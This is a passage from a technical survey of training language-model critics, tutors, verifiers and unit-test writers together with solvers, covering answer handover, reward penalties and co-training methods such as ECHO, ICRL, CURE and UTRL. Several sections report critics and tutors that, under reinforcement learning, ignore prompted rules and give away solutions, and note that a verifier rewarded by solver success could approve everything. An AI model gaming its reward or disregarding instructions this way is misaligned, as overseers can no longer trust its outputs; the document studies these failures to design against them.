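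The two critics may not have had equal training data either. The high-level critic learned from the runs of two coding agents, but the paper gives the number of detailed training examples for only one agent's runs, CWM-32B's. If the detailed critic learned only from those runs, it should be compared with a high-level critic trained on the same runs, which led to 11.4% and 23.6%. The detailed critic would then be ahead by six and five tasks, respectively. The explanation in *Steer, Don't Solve*, that a small model can't reliably learn to dictate code, is plausible, but these results don't establish it.

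### When is handover a problem?

When only the result matters, it can be harmless for a critic to hand over the answer. Someone who needs a bug fixed usually doesn't care which model wrote the patch. Agents solved far more tasks with detailed critiques from Opus. The critiques also lowered the combined cost of agent and critic per solved task from about $1.00 to $0.83 for Qwen3-32B, though they raised it slightly, from $0.45 to $0.50, for Qwen3-Next-80B. A developer who has access to a strong critic and only needs the tasks solved has little reason to forbid code in its feedback.

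The main objection to handing over the answer is that it limits the pair to what the critic can do alone. If a critic can solve 40% of a set of tasks and its solver 70%, a solver that always copies the critic's answer falls to 40%. The solver can avoid some of this loss by checking the critic's answers, but only if it can recognise wrong ones. The limit matters most when a small critic advises a larger model, which is the arrangement that makes critics cheap to train.

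When the critic is the stronger model, developers could run it alone and avoid paying for the solver. Using it as an occasional adviser may still be cheaper, since it writes only one short text every few steps. *Steer, Don't Solve* reports no score for Opus working alone as the coding agent, so it doesn't show whether the pair was the better use of money.

The limit may also help explain why the small advisor that Asawa and colleagues trained brought no significant gain in mathematics. If the advisor solved problems no better than the model it advised, handing over its solutions would not help. As Polezhaev and colleagues point out, Asawa and colleagues didn't analyse whether their advisor handed over solutions more often over its 20 passes through the data.

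Tutoring is meant to prepare the learner to solve the next problem without help, and handing over the answer defeats that purpose. This is why most of the tested remedies come from tutoring.

### Instructions and filters

The easiest remedy is to tell the critic not to solve the task. Xie and colleagues did this in CTRL's prompt, and Polezhaev and colleagues gave more detailed instructions. Their prompt for household chores forbids commands, actions and complete action sequences, although the critic sees a list of the actions currently available, and their prompt for multi-step questions forbids answering the question or performing a search. But the reward only penalises the wrong format, so a critic that disobeys and puts the answer in the advice section still gets full credit if the solver succeeds.

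During training, a model can stop following an instruction if the reward doesn't depend on it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors trained with little or no penalty for giving away answers gave them away even when prompted not to. Some stated the solution outright, while others reduced the problem to a fragment such as "2+3=?".

Training a critic to imitate critiques that obey the rule works better than the instruction alone. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, 19.3% of the untrained 8-billion-parameter critic's outputs contained invented commands, despite the high-level prompt. After supervised fine-tuning on Opus's high-level critiques, none did. But in two published examples, the trained critic still directed the agent to a specific line of a file, although the prompt says never to suggest where to look. These critics weren't trained on outcomes, and reinforcement learning could undo what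 they learned unless a strong penalty keeps the critic close to its starting point.

Developers could also use a program to reject any critique that contains the known answer or a block of code and give it a reward of −1 before the solver runs, much as Polezhaev and colleagues do with malformed critiques. But a filter for exact text would miss a fragment such as "2+3=?", and it would wrongly reject a critique that quotes the solver's own correct answer to approve it.

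### Penalties

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues put the rule into the reward:

**R = share of right answers after the conversation − λ if a judge rejects the conversation**

The judge, another language model, checks whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether its guidance was helpful. If handover always leads to right answers and the judge always detects it, handover earns 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, a tutor that only guides the solver earns more than this if the solver then succeeds more than half the time. At λ = 1 or above, handover can't earn more than a conversation the judge accepts. If the judge detects only 80% of handovers, the penalty is weaker, and handover earns an average of 0.2 at λ = 1 and −0.2 at λ = 1.5.

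The results on 500 test problems were:

| Training | Gain in the solver's success rate (points) | Solution given away (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |

Even a moderate penalty removed most of the handovers. The results are uneven between penalties of 0.75 and 1.25, probably because training runs vary. The largest penalty reduced the gain by 15 points compared with no penalty, but part of the lost gain had come from copying. At λ = 1.5, the tutor still helped the solver almost twice as much as before training, while giving away far fewer solutions.

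A penalty on overlap would work similarly without a judge. The reward could fall with the share of the solver's answer that appears word for word in the critique. If copying the whole solution reduced the reward by 0.5, that critique would earn less than the better advice in the earlier example, which succeeded 60% of the time. The penalty is easier to apply to a long patch than to a short answer, because when the whole answer is one number, any critique that mentions the number overlaps completely. Even with a patch, though, a critic can avoid the penalty by describing each line in words.

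### Testing the solver on a different problem

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) changed the tutor's reward to depend on how much a solver improves on a variant of the problem they discussed. The solver, a frozen Llama-3.1-8B, is tested on the variant, which has different numbers or a different story, before and after the tutoring. In the second test, a placeholder replaces everything the tutor wrote, so the solver sees only its own side of the conversation. The gain is measured as a fraction of the largest gain possible, so if the success rate rises from 40% to 55%, the gain is 0.15 out of 0.60, or 0.25.

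Giving away the answer to the first problem doesn't directly answer the second. Even so, this test didn't stop handover. Macina and colleagues therefore added two conditions, which they call gates. If a judge finds a factual error or a handover, the tutor receives a fixed penalty instead of its usual reward. They trained 4-billion-parameter tutors with and without parts of the method:

| Training | Solver's gain on the variant | Solution given away (%) |
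|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31 |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61 |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47 |

The solver gained about equally whether or not the tutor handed over the solution, presumably because it can restate a worked solution in its own words and apply the method to the variant. Handover no longer earned extra reward, but it wasn't penalized either, so training did not discourage it. Adding the gates did, and halved the rate to 31%, which is still high. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, so the differences are only rough.

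Testing on a variant suits tutoring better than ordinary criticism. A critic that helps an agent fix one bug should point to that bug, and testing on a different bug would reward the critic for general lessons that the user didn't ask for. The gates, however, would work for almost any critic.

### Withholding information

One way to keep critics from handing over the answer is to withhold it from them. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) used a judge model to check for leaks in the feedback that several models gave a solver, Gemma 4 26B. At most 5% of the replies gave away confidential information that made the problem trivial. The rate was lowest when the model giving feedback had seen neither the correct answer nor a reference solution.

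Withholding the reference solution is sensible, but it only stops the critic from giving away solutions it can't find itself. Macina and colleagues' tutor never saw the reference solution, yet without the gates it still gave away a solution in 61% of conversations.

Tasks that require further observations make handover even harder, because the critic doesn't yet have the necessary information. If an agent still has to find two passages before it can answer a question, a critic can suggest what to search for but usually can't supply the answer. But Polezhaev and colleagues acknowledge that using tools doesn't rule out handover. The critic also sees the evidence the agent collects, and at some point either could write the answer.

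Polezhaev and colleagues' published examples show critics handing over the answer. In a customer-service task, the critic told the agent to call a return function and gave the exact item number. In another, it dictated the new address and product details for an order. In a web-research task, it wrote out the title of the paper that the agent should submit as its answer. These critics had trained on multi-step questions with a prompt that forbade answering. The paper doesn't include the critic's prompts for customer service and web research, so it is unclear whether these critiques broke a rule.

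Such critiques can still contain good advice. In the order example, updating the item first locks the address, and the critic put the address update first. In the research example, the agent had already found the right title. An untrained critic sent it to investigate a supposed mismatch, and the agent submitted no valid title. The trained critic told it to stop and answer. That critic also named the title, which added little information, but its advice to stop mattered.

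### How to detect handover

The most direct test is to score the critic as a solver. Developers give it the problem and everything it would normally see, ask for an answer, and compare its success rate with that of the critic and solver together. If both rates are 60% and the two succeed on the same problems, the solver is probably copying. If the pair reaches 75%, the solver must be contributing. Repeating the test during training shows whether the pair improves only as fast as the critic does alone. A high critic score isn't enough to show that the critic hands over answers, because it may be able to solve a problem and still give only advice.

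Polezhaev and colleagues' explanation suggests a second test for whether a critic is handing over answers. When the solver copies a solution from a critique, its repeated runs agree, so it succeeds almost always or almost never with that critique. Developers can run the solver several times after each critique and check whether the success rates move towards 0 and 1 during training. They also need the solver's success rates without a critique for comparison, because very easy and very hard problems produce the same pattern.

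*Steer, Don't Solve* measures text overlap, which is easy to compute but needs a better baseline than high-level critiques, since those contain almost no code to copy. The agent might have written some of the matching lines anyway. Running it without a critic and counting how often it produces the same lines would give a fairer comparison. Developers could also delete answers and code from the critiques and run the agent again. A large drop in success would mean that the agent relied on the deleted parts.

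Judge models can detect when a critic gives away the answer in paraphrase, but the leak rates they measure depend heavily on the judge and the set-up. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reported that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave away the solution in 29.3% of conversations. Macina and colleagues reported 93% for the same model, with a different judge, different problems and longer conversations. Leak rates can therefore be used to compare critics within one experiment, but not across papers.

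Some of Caddie's results could be explained by the critic giving solvers the answer. On questions with supplied passages, four solvers succeeded 22% to 47% of the time alone and 42% to 56% with the trained critic. Copying the critic's answers would bring the solvers' scores closer together, but so would advice that helps weaker solvers most. Polezhaev and colleagues also trained a model of the critic's size to answer these questions directly, and it scored 49.69%, so a trained critic might know the answer about half the time. The best solver scored six points higher than that with the critic's help, but the difference is only about one and a half standard errors. The researchers don't report how often the critic would have answered correctly, which is needed to distinguish the two explanations.

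## Should the critic and the solver be trained together?

A critic is easier to train when the solver is frozen, but its advice can become outdated as developers improve the solver. *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, by Bao, Yu and colleagues, describes a similar problem with training data: critiques of answers from an earlier version of a model don't match the current version's mistakes. Co-training, which updates the critic and the solver in the same training process, is meant to keep the critic's advice suited to the current solver.

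### A solver that outgrows its critic

Polezhaev and colleagues measured how much less useful a critic becomes when its solver improves. They trained Qwen3-4B directly on MuSiQue questions with supplied passages until its success rate stopped rising, then froze it. They paired this solver with critics from their main experiment and with a new critic trained on the solver's continuations.

| Solver | Critic | Supplied passages (%) | Wikipedia (%) |
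|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 21.56 | 10.38 |
| Original | Original | 46.88 | 21.13 |
| Trained | None | 49.69 | 19.69 |
| Trained | Original | 51.69 | 24.44 |
| Trained | Retrained | 63.56 | 23.38 |

With supplied passages, the original critic added 25 points to the original solver's success rate but only 2.00 to the trained solver's. The retrained critic added 13.88, with a standard error of 2.35. Much of the original critic's advice may have been redundant rather than wrong, because the trained solver had learned to avoid the same mistakes by itself.

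On Wikipedia, the original critic added 4.75 points and the retrained critic added 3.69, a difference well within the margin of error. Retraining used only supplied passages, where it helped most, so the Wikipedia result measures how well it transfers to another kind of search.

Training the solver directly (49.69%) did slightly better than giving the original solver a critic (46.88%). The difference could be chance, but the trained solver takes less compute to run because it needs no critiques. A developer who can train the solver has good reason to do that first and add a critic once the solver stops improving. The final score of 63.56% is 14 points higher than that of a model of the critic's size trained directly on the questions, so the solver was probably not just copying the critic's answers.

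### ECHO: updating both models at every step

Polezhaev and colleagues trained the solver and the critic one after the other. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, instead update both at every training step. Their method, ECHO, uses two separate models that start out identical. A training step works like this:

1. The solver attempts a task once, and an official evaluator scores the attempt from 0 to 1.
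2. The critic reads the task, the attempt, the score and the scoring criteria, and writes eight critiques.
3. The solver starts the task again eight times, each time with a different critique in its prompt.
4. The evaluator scores the eight revisions. GRPO then updates the solver to favour the higher-scoring revisions and the critic to favour the critiques that led to them.

The critic's prompt tells it to accept the official score as correct. The critic should write "none" if the attempt has full marks, and otherwise give one or two general suggestions without mentioning details of the attempt. It therefore never has to judge whether an attempt succeeded, and the ban on details makes it harder for the critic to give away the solution. But using this critic after training requires a score for each attempt, which many real tasks don't supply.

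If s₀ is the score of the first attempt and s₁ the score of the revision, the critique's reward is

**reward = ln[ (1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1) ]**

Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a reward of 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 gives 0.05. Li and colleagues chose this formula so that the critic would keep looking for small faults in nearly perfect attempts. But GRPO removes part of the intended effect, because s₀ is the same for all eight critiques and so doesn't affect their advantages.

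The formula still changes how revisions compare with one another. If three revisions score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the step from 0.9 to 1.0 counts 63% as much as the step from 0.5 to 0.9, compared with 25% under plain scores. The formula makes no difference on tasks scored only 0 or 1. On the two tasks with graded scores, replacing the formula with the plain change in score lowered results by 2.0 to 4.3 points.

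The tests covered WebShop, ALFWorld, simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and search questions (DeepSearch). The scores below compare ECHO with ordinary GRPO training of the solver and with a version that keeps the critic fixed:

| Solver | Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Solver only | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | ECHO, fixed critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
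| Qwen3-4B | ECHO | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Solver only | 83.55 | 89.50 | 81.24 | 42.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ECHO, fixed critic | 84.99 | 92.50 | 72.19 | 42.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ECHO | 89.97 | 93.75 | 85.63 | 46.75 |

Updating the critic instead of keeping it fixed raised the average by 8.3 points for the smaller solver and 6.0 for the larger. (The paper reports 9.25 for the smaller, which doesn't match the rows in its table.) The effect was largest on SciWorld, where both solvers scored about 10 points lower when trained with the fixed critic than when trained without a critic.

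Li and colleagues attribute these losses to outdated feedback, but their fixed critic appears never to have been trained. If so, the comparison shows only that a trained critic beats an untrained one. To isolate the effect of outdated feedback, they could train the critic alongside an early solver, then freeze the critic and continue training the solver.

Their other measurements give better evidence that a co-trained critic keeps up. Early in training, retrying a WebShop task with a critique raised the score by 6.54 points on average, and retrying without one raised it by 0.81. Late in training, the gains were 7.54 with a critique and 0.23 without, so critiques remained useful even after the solver had improved a great deal. The critiques also became more specific, as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge, classed 13% of the early WebShop critiques as fine-grained and 42% of the late ones.

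Some of the benefit may come from the scoring criteria, which the critic sees and can pass on to the solver. Li and colleagues suggest that the rapid early gains on DeepSearch came from correcting the format of answers. Putting the criteria in the solver's prompt would show how much the critic adds beyond them.

ECHO took 11% to 25% longer to train than ordinary GRPO. The increase is small because GRPO also samples a group of attempts for every task, and a critique is short compared with a whole attempt. These times don't reflect the extra memory needed to train a second model.

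In these environments, training the solver raised scores far more than training the critic. The untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 7.80 over the four tasks. RCO, which trains a critic but leaves the solver frozen, reached 20.22. Ordinary solver training reached 70.57, and ECHO reached 77.85.

### Rewarding advice that the solver can follow

A critique can also be accurate but too demanding for its solver. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, using creative writing and research reports, where no program can check the result. On 1,000 writing tasks, they gave a Qwen3-8B solver critiques from an 8-billion-parameter critic and a 32-billion-parameter critic. A judge model rated the larger critic's critiques 0.13 points better on a ten-point scale, but the solver followed them 0.22 points less closely. A 32-billion-parameter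 solver followed the same critiques a full point more closely than the smaller solver did.

In one example, the solver had to revise a martial-arts story about calligraphy. The smaller critic's feedback was to add a former rival and give the mentor a stronger role, and the solver made both changes. The larger critic's feedback was to coordinate changes to the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The solver adopted a few symbols but left most of the rest undone. Kim and colleagues chose this example because it shows the pattern clearly, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures occur.

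They train the critic with a reward called TAIScore, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the instruction, the first response, the critique and the revision. It rates four things from 1 to 10:

- whether the critique names a real and important weakness and suggests a usable change
- whether the solver follows the critique
- whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique addressed
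- whether the critique and the revision stay faithful to the instruction

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which becomes the critic's reward. No fixed formula combines the four ratings. The judge's instructions call for a low score if the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique.

Even with an ordinary outcome reward, improvements unrelated to the critique don't favor any one critique on average, because they are equally likely after each of the four the critic writes for a response. TAIScore may still reduce the noise they cause. It also has a finer scale than the outcome reward used for comparison, which gave only 0, 0.5 or 1. If all four revisions beat the original, that reward can't rank the critiques, but TAIScore can. An outcome reward on a ten-point scale would be a fairer comparison.

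TAIScore also depends on the judge's ability to identify why a text improved. When Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, it agreed with the original judge on 77.9% of the pairs where neither gave a tie. This agreement makes it less likely that the reward reflects one judge's particular preferences, although both judges could still favour obvious changes that are easy to match to a critique.

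### Alternating between critic and solver

Full co-training in this system has three rounds, each with two stages. In the first stage, the solver stays frozen while GRPO trains the critic on 2,000 writing or research tasks. In the second stage, the critic stays frozen and the solver revises its responses using the new critiques. A judge that can't see the critiques compares each revision with the original, and 2,000 of the preferred revisions become training examples.

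The solver learns from these through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts:

**loss = −log σ( 0.1 × [ log(π(revision) / π₀(revision)) − log(π(original) / π₀(original)) ] )**

Here π is the solver's current probability of writing a text from the instruction alone, π₀ is the same probability before this round's update, and σ is the logistic function. Lowering the loss makes the revision more probable relative to the original. The solver learns to write something closer to the revised text on its first attempt, so it no longer needs the critic after training.

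The results below are for the solver's direct responses. The last column gives the share of reference key points that its research reports covered:

| Critic used to train the solver | WritingBench | HelloBench, text generation | Key points covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained solver) | 72.33 | 39.14 | 71.93 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 | 50.93 | 73.46 |
| Trained on outcomes | 75.63 | 45.14 | 74.37 |
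| Trained on critique quality | 75.18 | 49.75 | 74.19 |
| Trained on TAIScore | 75.96 | 53.78 | 75.21 |
| TAIScore, three alternating rounds | 76.72 | 54.62 | 76.14 |

An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on TAIScore beat the untrained critic fifteen times its size, though only by half a point on WritingBench. Alternating rounds of training added less than a point on each measure shown. Human raters saw a clearer difference. In 36 of 50 pairs of responses, a majority preferred the solver from alternating training, and in 5 a majority preferred the one from single-stage training.

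The alternating rounds may have helped because they gave the solver fresh training examples, rather than because they updated the critic. In co-training, the solver received three updates, each based on new responses from its latest version. The other solvers received one update on the same total number of examples, all based on the original solver's responses. Fresh examples often help preference training by themselves, so separating the two effects requires a control with three such solver updates and a fixed critic.

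The evidence that the critiques themselves matter is stronger. Before any solver training, revising with the TAIScore critic's feedback raised the WritingBench score by 2.78 points. Revising without a critique raised it by 0.97, and revising with a critique written for a different response raised it by 0.55.

### ICRL: learning to succeed without the critique

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ICRL*, also want the solver to work without its critic, but they use one model for both roles, with a different prompt for each. After a failed attempt, the model writes a critique and then starts the task again with the critique in its prompt. The critique gets a reward of 1 if the new attempt succeeds. Otherwise, the reward is the change in score, which is always zero on pass-or-fail tasks.

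The successful attempt then becomes training material for the solver, with the critique removed from the prompt. This creates a mismatch, because the solver wrote the text with help and might never have written it alone. Lin and colleagues therefore weight each token in the update by

**w = probability of the token without the critique / probability of the token with it**

and cap the weight at 2. In one of their examples, the task was to cool an apple and put it in the microwave. The solver had tried to cool it in the sink, and the critique advised using the fridge. Suppose the solver then chooses "fridge" with a probability of 0.8, but would have chosen it with a probability of only 0.08 without the critique. The weight is 0.1, so this word affects the solver's training a tenth as much as a word that it would have written anyway.

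The method therefore gives the least weight to the words that the critique contributed. As the solver becomes more likely to choose "fridge" by itself, the weight grows. The average weight rose during training, and removing the weights lowered the average result from 69.8% to 67.8%. But if a critique contains an idea that the solver would almost never produce by itself, the weight stays close to zero and the solver learns little from it. ICRL probably strengthens behaviour the solver can already produce more than it teaches new behaviour.

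The average scores without critiques at test time were:

| Training | Agent tasks, 4B | Agent tasks, 8B | Mathematics, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, solver only | 49.2 | 52.8 | 68.3 |
| Critique-GRPO | 55.9 | 56.6 | 73.3 |
| ICRL | 57.0 | 57.8 | 75.3 |

Critique-GRPO, an earlier method in which the solver learns from critiques but the critic is not trained, achieves most of ICRL's improvement over ordinary GRPO. ICRL adds one to two points, some of which may come from the token weights. Lin and colleagues didn't test ICRL with a fixed critic, so it's unclear how much training the critic helps. The comparison with ordinary GRPO also favours ICRL because every failed attempt gets a critique and a second try, which can nearly double the number of solver runs.

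Sharing one model may also help because practice in judging solutions can improve the model's own. *Critique-Coder* (2025) reports that a coding model trained on a mixture of solving and judging scored 2.4 points higher on LiveCodeBench than one trained only on solving. A model trained only on judging did worse than one trained only on solving.

### Moving targets

In co-training, each model learns from a partner that keeps changing. A critique that worked earlier in training may fail because the solver has changed, and the solver may receive worse advice while the critic is trying new kinds of feedback. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analysed a more severe form of this problem in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, where one model's judgements serve as the other's reward. An immature reward model gives noisy rewards, which slow the other model's learning. The poorly trained model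 then gives the reward model little to learn from.

Critics that only write advice are safer in this respect. In ECHO and ICRL, the reward comes from the task environment, so a bad critique can waste an attempt but can't make a wrong answer count as right, as a verifier trained together with its solver can if it supplies the reward. In ICRL's training on ALFWorld, the solver's average reward rose from about 40% to over 90% and the critic's from about 26% to 60%, although the critic's fluctuated more.

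As the solver improves, the critic also has fewer failures to learn from. ICRL samples eight first attempts per task and critiques the ones that fail. At a 40% success rate, about five fail, but at 90% fewer than one does on average, which is usually too few for GRPO to compare. Late in training, the critic therefore learns mainly from the hardest tasks.

Training the solver first and the critic afterwards, as Polezhaev and colleagues did, avoids training either model against one that is still changing. Updating the critic produced a larger gain in their work than in Kim and colleagues' alternating rounds, and that gain also exceeded ICRL's advantage over Critique-GRPO, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Training in sequence is the simpler choice if the critic will still be available when the solver is in use. Co-training makes more sense if the goal is a solver that works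 alone, because the critiques then have to be useful throughout the solver's training.

### Do the two adapt only to each other?

A critic that trains with one solver may learn advice that suits only that solver. Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same starting model, each with a different solver, and then used each critic to train Qwen3-8B. All three helped, but the critic trained with Qwen3-8B helped most, leading to a WritingBench score of 75.96. The critics trained with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B led to scores of 75.08 and 74.62, both below the 75.41 reached with the untrained 120-billion-parameter critic.

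The solver could also become dependent on its partner's way of writing. Lin and colleagues tested this by giving their trained 8-billion-parameter solver critiques from other models:

| Critic | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Tokens per critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 76.0 | – |
| ICRL's own, 8B | 95.0 | 78.5 | 57 and 94 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 95.0 | 79.0 | 922 and 975 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.5 | 80.0 | 527 and 418 |

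The solver used advice from unfamiliar critics just as well, so it had not become dependent on its own critic. But the table also shows that co-training gave the critic no special advantage with its solver, since larger critics without that training were equally useful. The co-trained critic's main advantage is that it is smaller and writes much shorter critiques, although the token counts may leave out some of its reasoning. In a published example, it wrote well over a hundred words of reasoning before giving three short tips.

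## How are solvers trained together with verifiers and unit-test writers?

ECHO and ICRL train a critic that gives advice, while in other systems the solver's partner returns a judgement. A verifier reads a solution and marks it right or wrong. A test writer produces unit tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. Developers use these judgements to reward the solver during training and to choose among its attempts afterwards.

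Developers reward verifiers and test writers for correct verdicts, as measured by a known answer, an expert's grade or a reference program. ECHO and ICRL can reward advice for the success of the solver's next attempt, but a verifier's score affects the solver only through parameter updates that combine many scores, so developers can't easily trace a later success to one verdict. They also can't reward the verifier when the solver scores highly, because the verifier sets those scores and could approve everything. In adversarial versions, the test writer gets a higher reward when the solver fails.

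### What imperfect tests can do

Generated tests are sometimes wrong, because the test writer has to work out the expected output itself. Several tests together can still be useful. Suppose a correct program passes a test 90% of the time and an incorrect program passes it 50% of the time. If the tests are independent, 0.9⁵ = 59% of correct programs and 0.5⁵ = 3% of incorrect ones pass all five. If one in ten of the solver's programs is correct, correct programs make up 17% of those that pass a single test and 68% of those that pass all five.

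Requiring programs to pass all five tests rejects 41% of the correct ones. Requiring at least four passes accepts 92% of correct programs and 19% of incorrect ones. Choosing the program that passes the most tests is often better, since this doesn't require a fixed threshold.

All these figures assume that the tests are independent. Five copies of the same test would still let through 90% and 50%. Tests written by one model fall in between, because they all miss the bugs that the model overlooks. *ATGen* (2025), which trains a test writer adversarially, reports that choosing programs with ten of its tests per problem worked about as well as using more. It attributes this to a training objective that favours finding one revealing test.

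### CURE: every program against every test

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, built a training method, CURE, around choosing the program that passes the most tests. One model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. A training step works like this:

1. For each programming task, the model writes 16 programs and, from the task description alone, 16 tests.
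2. A sandbox runs every program against every generated test and against the task's ground-truth tests. The results form a matrix of passes and failures.
3. Each program earns the number of ground-truth tests that it passes. A program counts as right if it passes all of them.
4. Each generated test earns a reward that depends on which programs pass it.
5. The training algorithm compares rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and updates the model on the programs and then on the tests.

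If every right program passes a generated test, the test earns the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any right program fails it, the test earns minus the number of wrong programs that pass it. Here is how four tests would score with two right programs (A and B) and three wrong ones (C, D and E):

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and revealing | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | +2 |
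| Correct but trivial | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| Repeats the mistake in C and D | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | −2 |
| Expects an output that no program gives | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 |

The last test is wrong but gets the same reward as the trivial one. This makes sense when tests are used to choose between programs, because a test that every program fails doesn't favour any of them.

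The reward estimates how much a test adds, on average, to a right program's lead over a wrong one. Let p be the probability that a test is correct, a the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the probability that a wrong program passes an incorrect test. Assuming that right programs pass all correct tests and fail all incorrect ones, the average lead per test is

**μ = p × (1 − a) − (1 − p) × b**

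If μ is positive, the chance that the right program scores higher is at least 1 − exp(−μ²m/8), so it approaches 1 as the number of tests m grows. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues measured a at 36.5% and b at 9.1% after training. If 70% of the tests are correct, these values make μ about 0.42. For 16 tests, the lower bound is then only 29%, but the exact probability under the same assumptions is over 99%. Shared blind spots are therefore a bigger concern than the number of tests.

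CURE trained on 4,500 CodeContests tasks with ground-truth tests but no reference programs. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) distinguishes training without reference code from training without reference supervision. Without a reference program, CURE has no way to check whether a generated test is correct when none of the 16 programs is right, and a test that every program fails gets the highest reward. This probably happens mostly on the hardest tasks.

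The results below are averages over five coding benchmarks. The last column shows accuracy when the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests and submits the program that passes the most:

| Model | Correct tests (%) | Right at first attempt (%) | Best of 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.3 | 30.2 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CURE | 60.0 | 34.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.2 | 35.8 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CURE | 82.9 | 42.1 | 53.8 |
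| Qwen3-4B | 52.4 | 63.4 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, CURE | 78.5 | 64.9 | 70.8 |

Training made the tests far more accurate, but the programs improved much less. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of correct tests doubled, but the gain from choosing among 16 programs instead of submitting the first one grew only from 9.4 to 11.7 points. Many of the new correct tests may have been too easy to separate right programs from plausible wrong ones. For Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length before answering, that gain barely changed.

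Wang and colleagues also used tests written by the trained 4-billion-parameter model to provide the reward for reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5-14B. Over 150 training steps, Qwen2.5-14B improved about as much as it did with ground-truth tests.

### RL Tango: a verdict on every step

*RL Tango* (2025) trains a solver for mathematics together with a verifier that labels each step of a solution correct or incorrect and then judges the whole. The training problems come with final answers but no labels for individual steps. The verifier's reward is

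**R = (1 if the final verdict is accurate) + 0.8 × format score**

where the format score falls if, for example, the verifier skips steps. Nothing in this reward checks the step labels. They improve only to the extent that checking steps carefully helps the verifier reach the right final verdict.

The solver learns from both its final answer and the step labels. In a solution with K steps, each label is worth +1/K or −1/K, and the solver's advantage is

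**A = (1 − α) × advantage from the final answer + α × advantage from the step labels**

With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.001 during training. The labels matter more at first than a weight of 0.1 suggests, because the second advantage sums the normalised labels of all the remaining steps, which means ten values early in a ten-step solution.

After 200 solver updates, the solver averaged 46.1% on five competition benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for one trained with GRPO on final answers alone. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 10% to 20%, but that is only three more problems out of 30. The 34 additional problems it solved on MATH-500 are better evidence. It reached the other solver's final accuracy after 60 updates, although this count leaves out the work of running and training the verifier.

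The verifier also became better at judging steps. Its average F1 score on ProcessBench, a set of solutions with marked errors, was 43.9, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size.

### Rewarding tests that break programs

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, reward the test writer for exposing faults in the solver's programs. Their method, UTRL, uses separate models for the two roles and needs a reference program for each task instead of ground-truth tests. A test is valid if the reference program passes it. The test writer produces a set of tests, and its reward is a weighted sum of two parts:

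- **discrimination** = share of the solver's programs that fail at least one valid test
- **validity** = number of valid tests / the larger of the number of tests written and a set minimum

If three of five tests are valid and four of the solver's six programs fail at least one of them, discrimination is 4/6 = 0.67. The solver's reward is the share of valid tests that its program passes.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in both roles on 15,249 tasks from TACO. To measure the quality of the tests, they had Qwen3-8B write 32 programs per task and chose the program that passed the most tests:

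| Source of the tests | Accuracy of the chosen program (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-4B after supervised fine-tuning | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, UTRL | 14.9 |
| Ground-truth tests | 20.3 |

UTRL closed about half the gap between the untrained model's tests and the ground-truth tests. The solver trained against the generated tests reached 15.3% accuracy, close to the 15.9% of a solver trained on ground-truth tests.

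In a comparison based on the same Qwen2.5-7B model and about 4,500 CodeContests tasks, UTRL's tests led to 14.1% accuracy and CURE's to 9.7%. This doesn't show that adversarial training caused the difference, because the methods also differ in other ways. UTRL trains the model to write a set of tests that cover different cases, while CURE trains it to write one test at a time. UTRL can also use the reference program to check every test, even when the solver hasn't produced a correct program.

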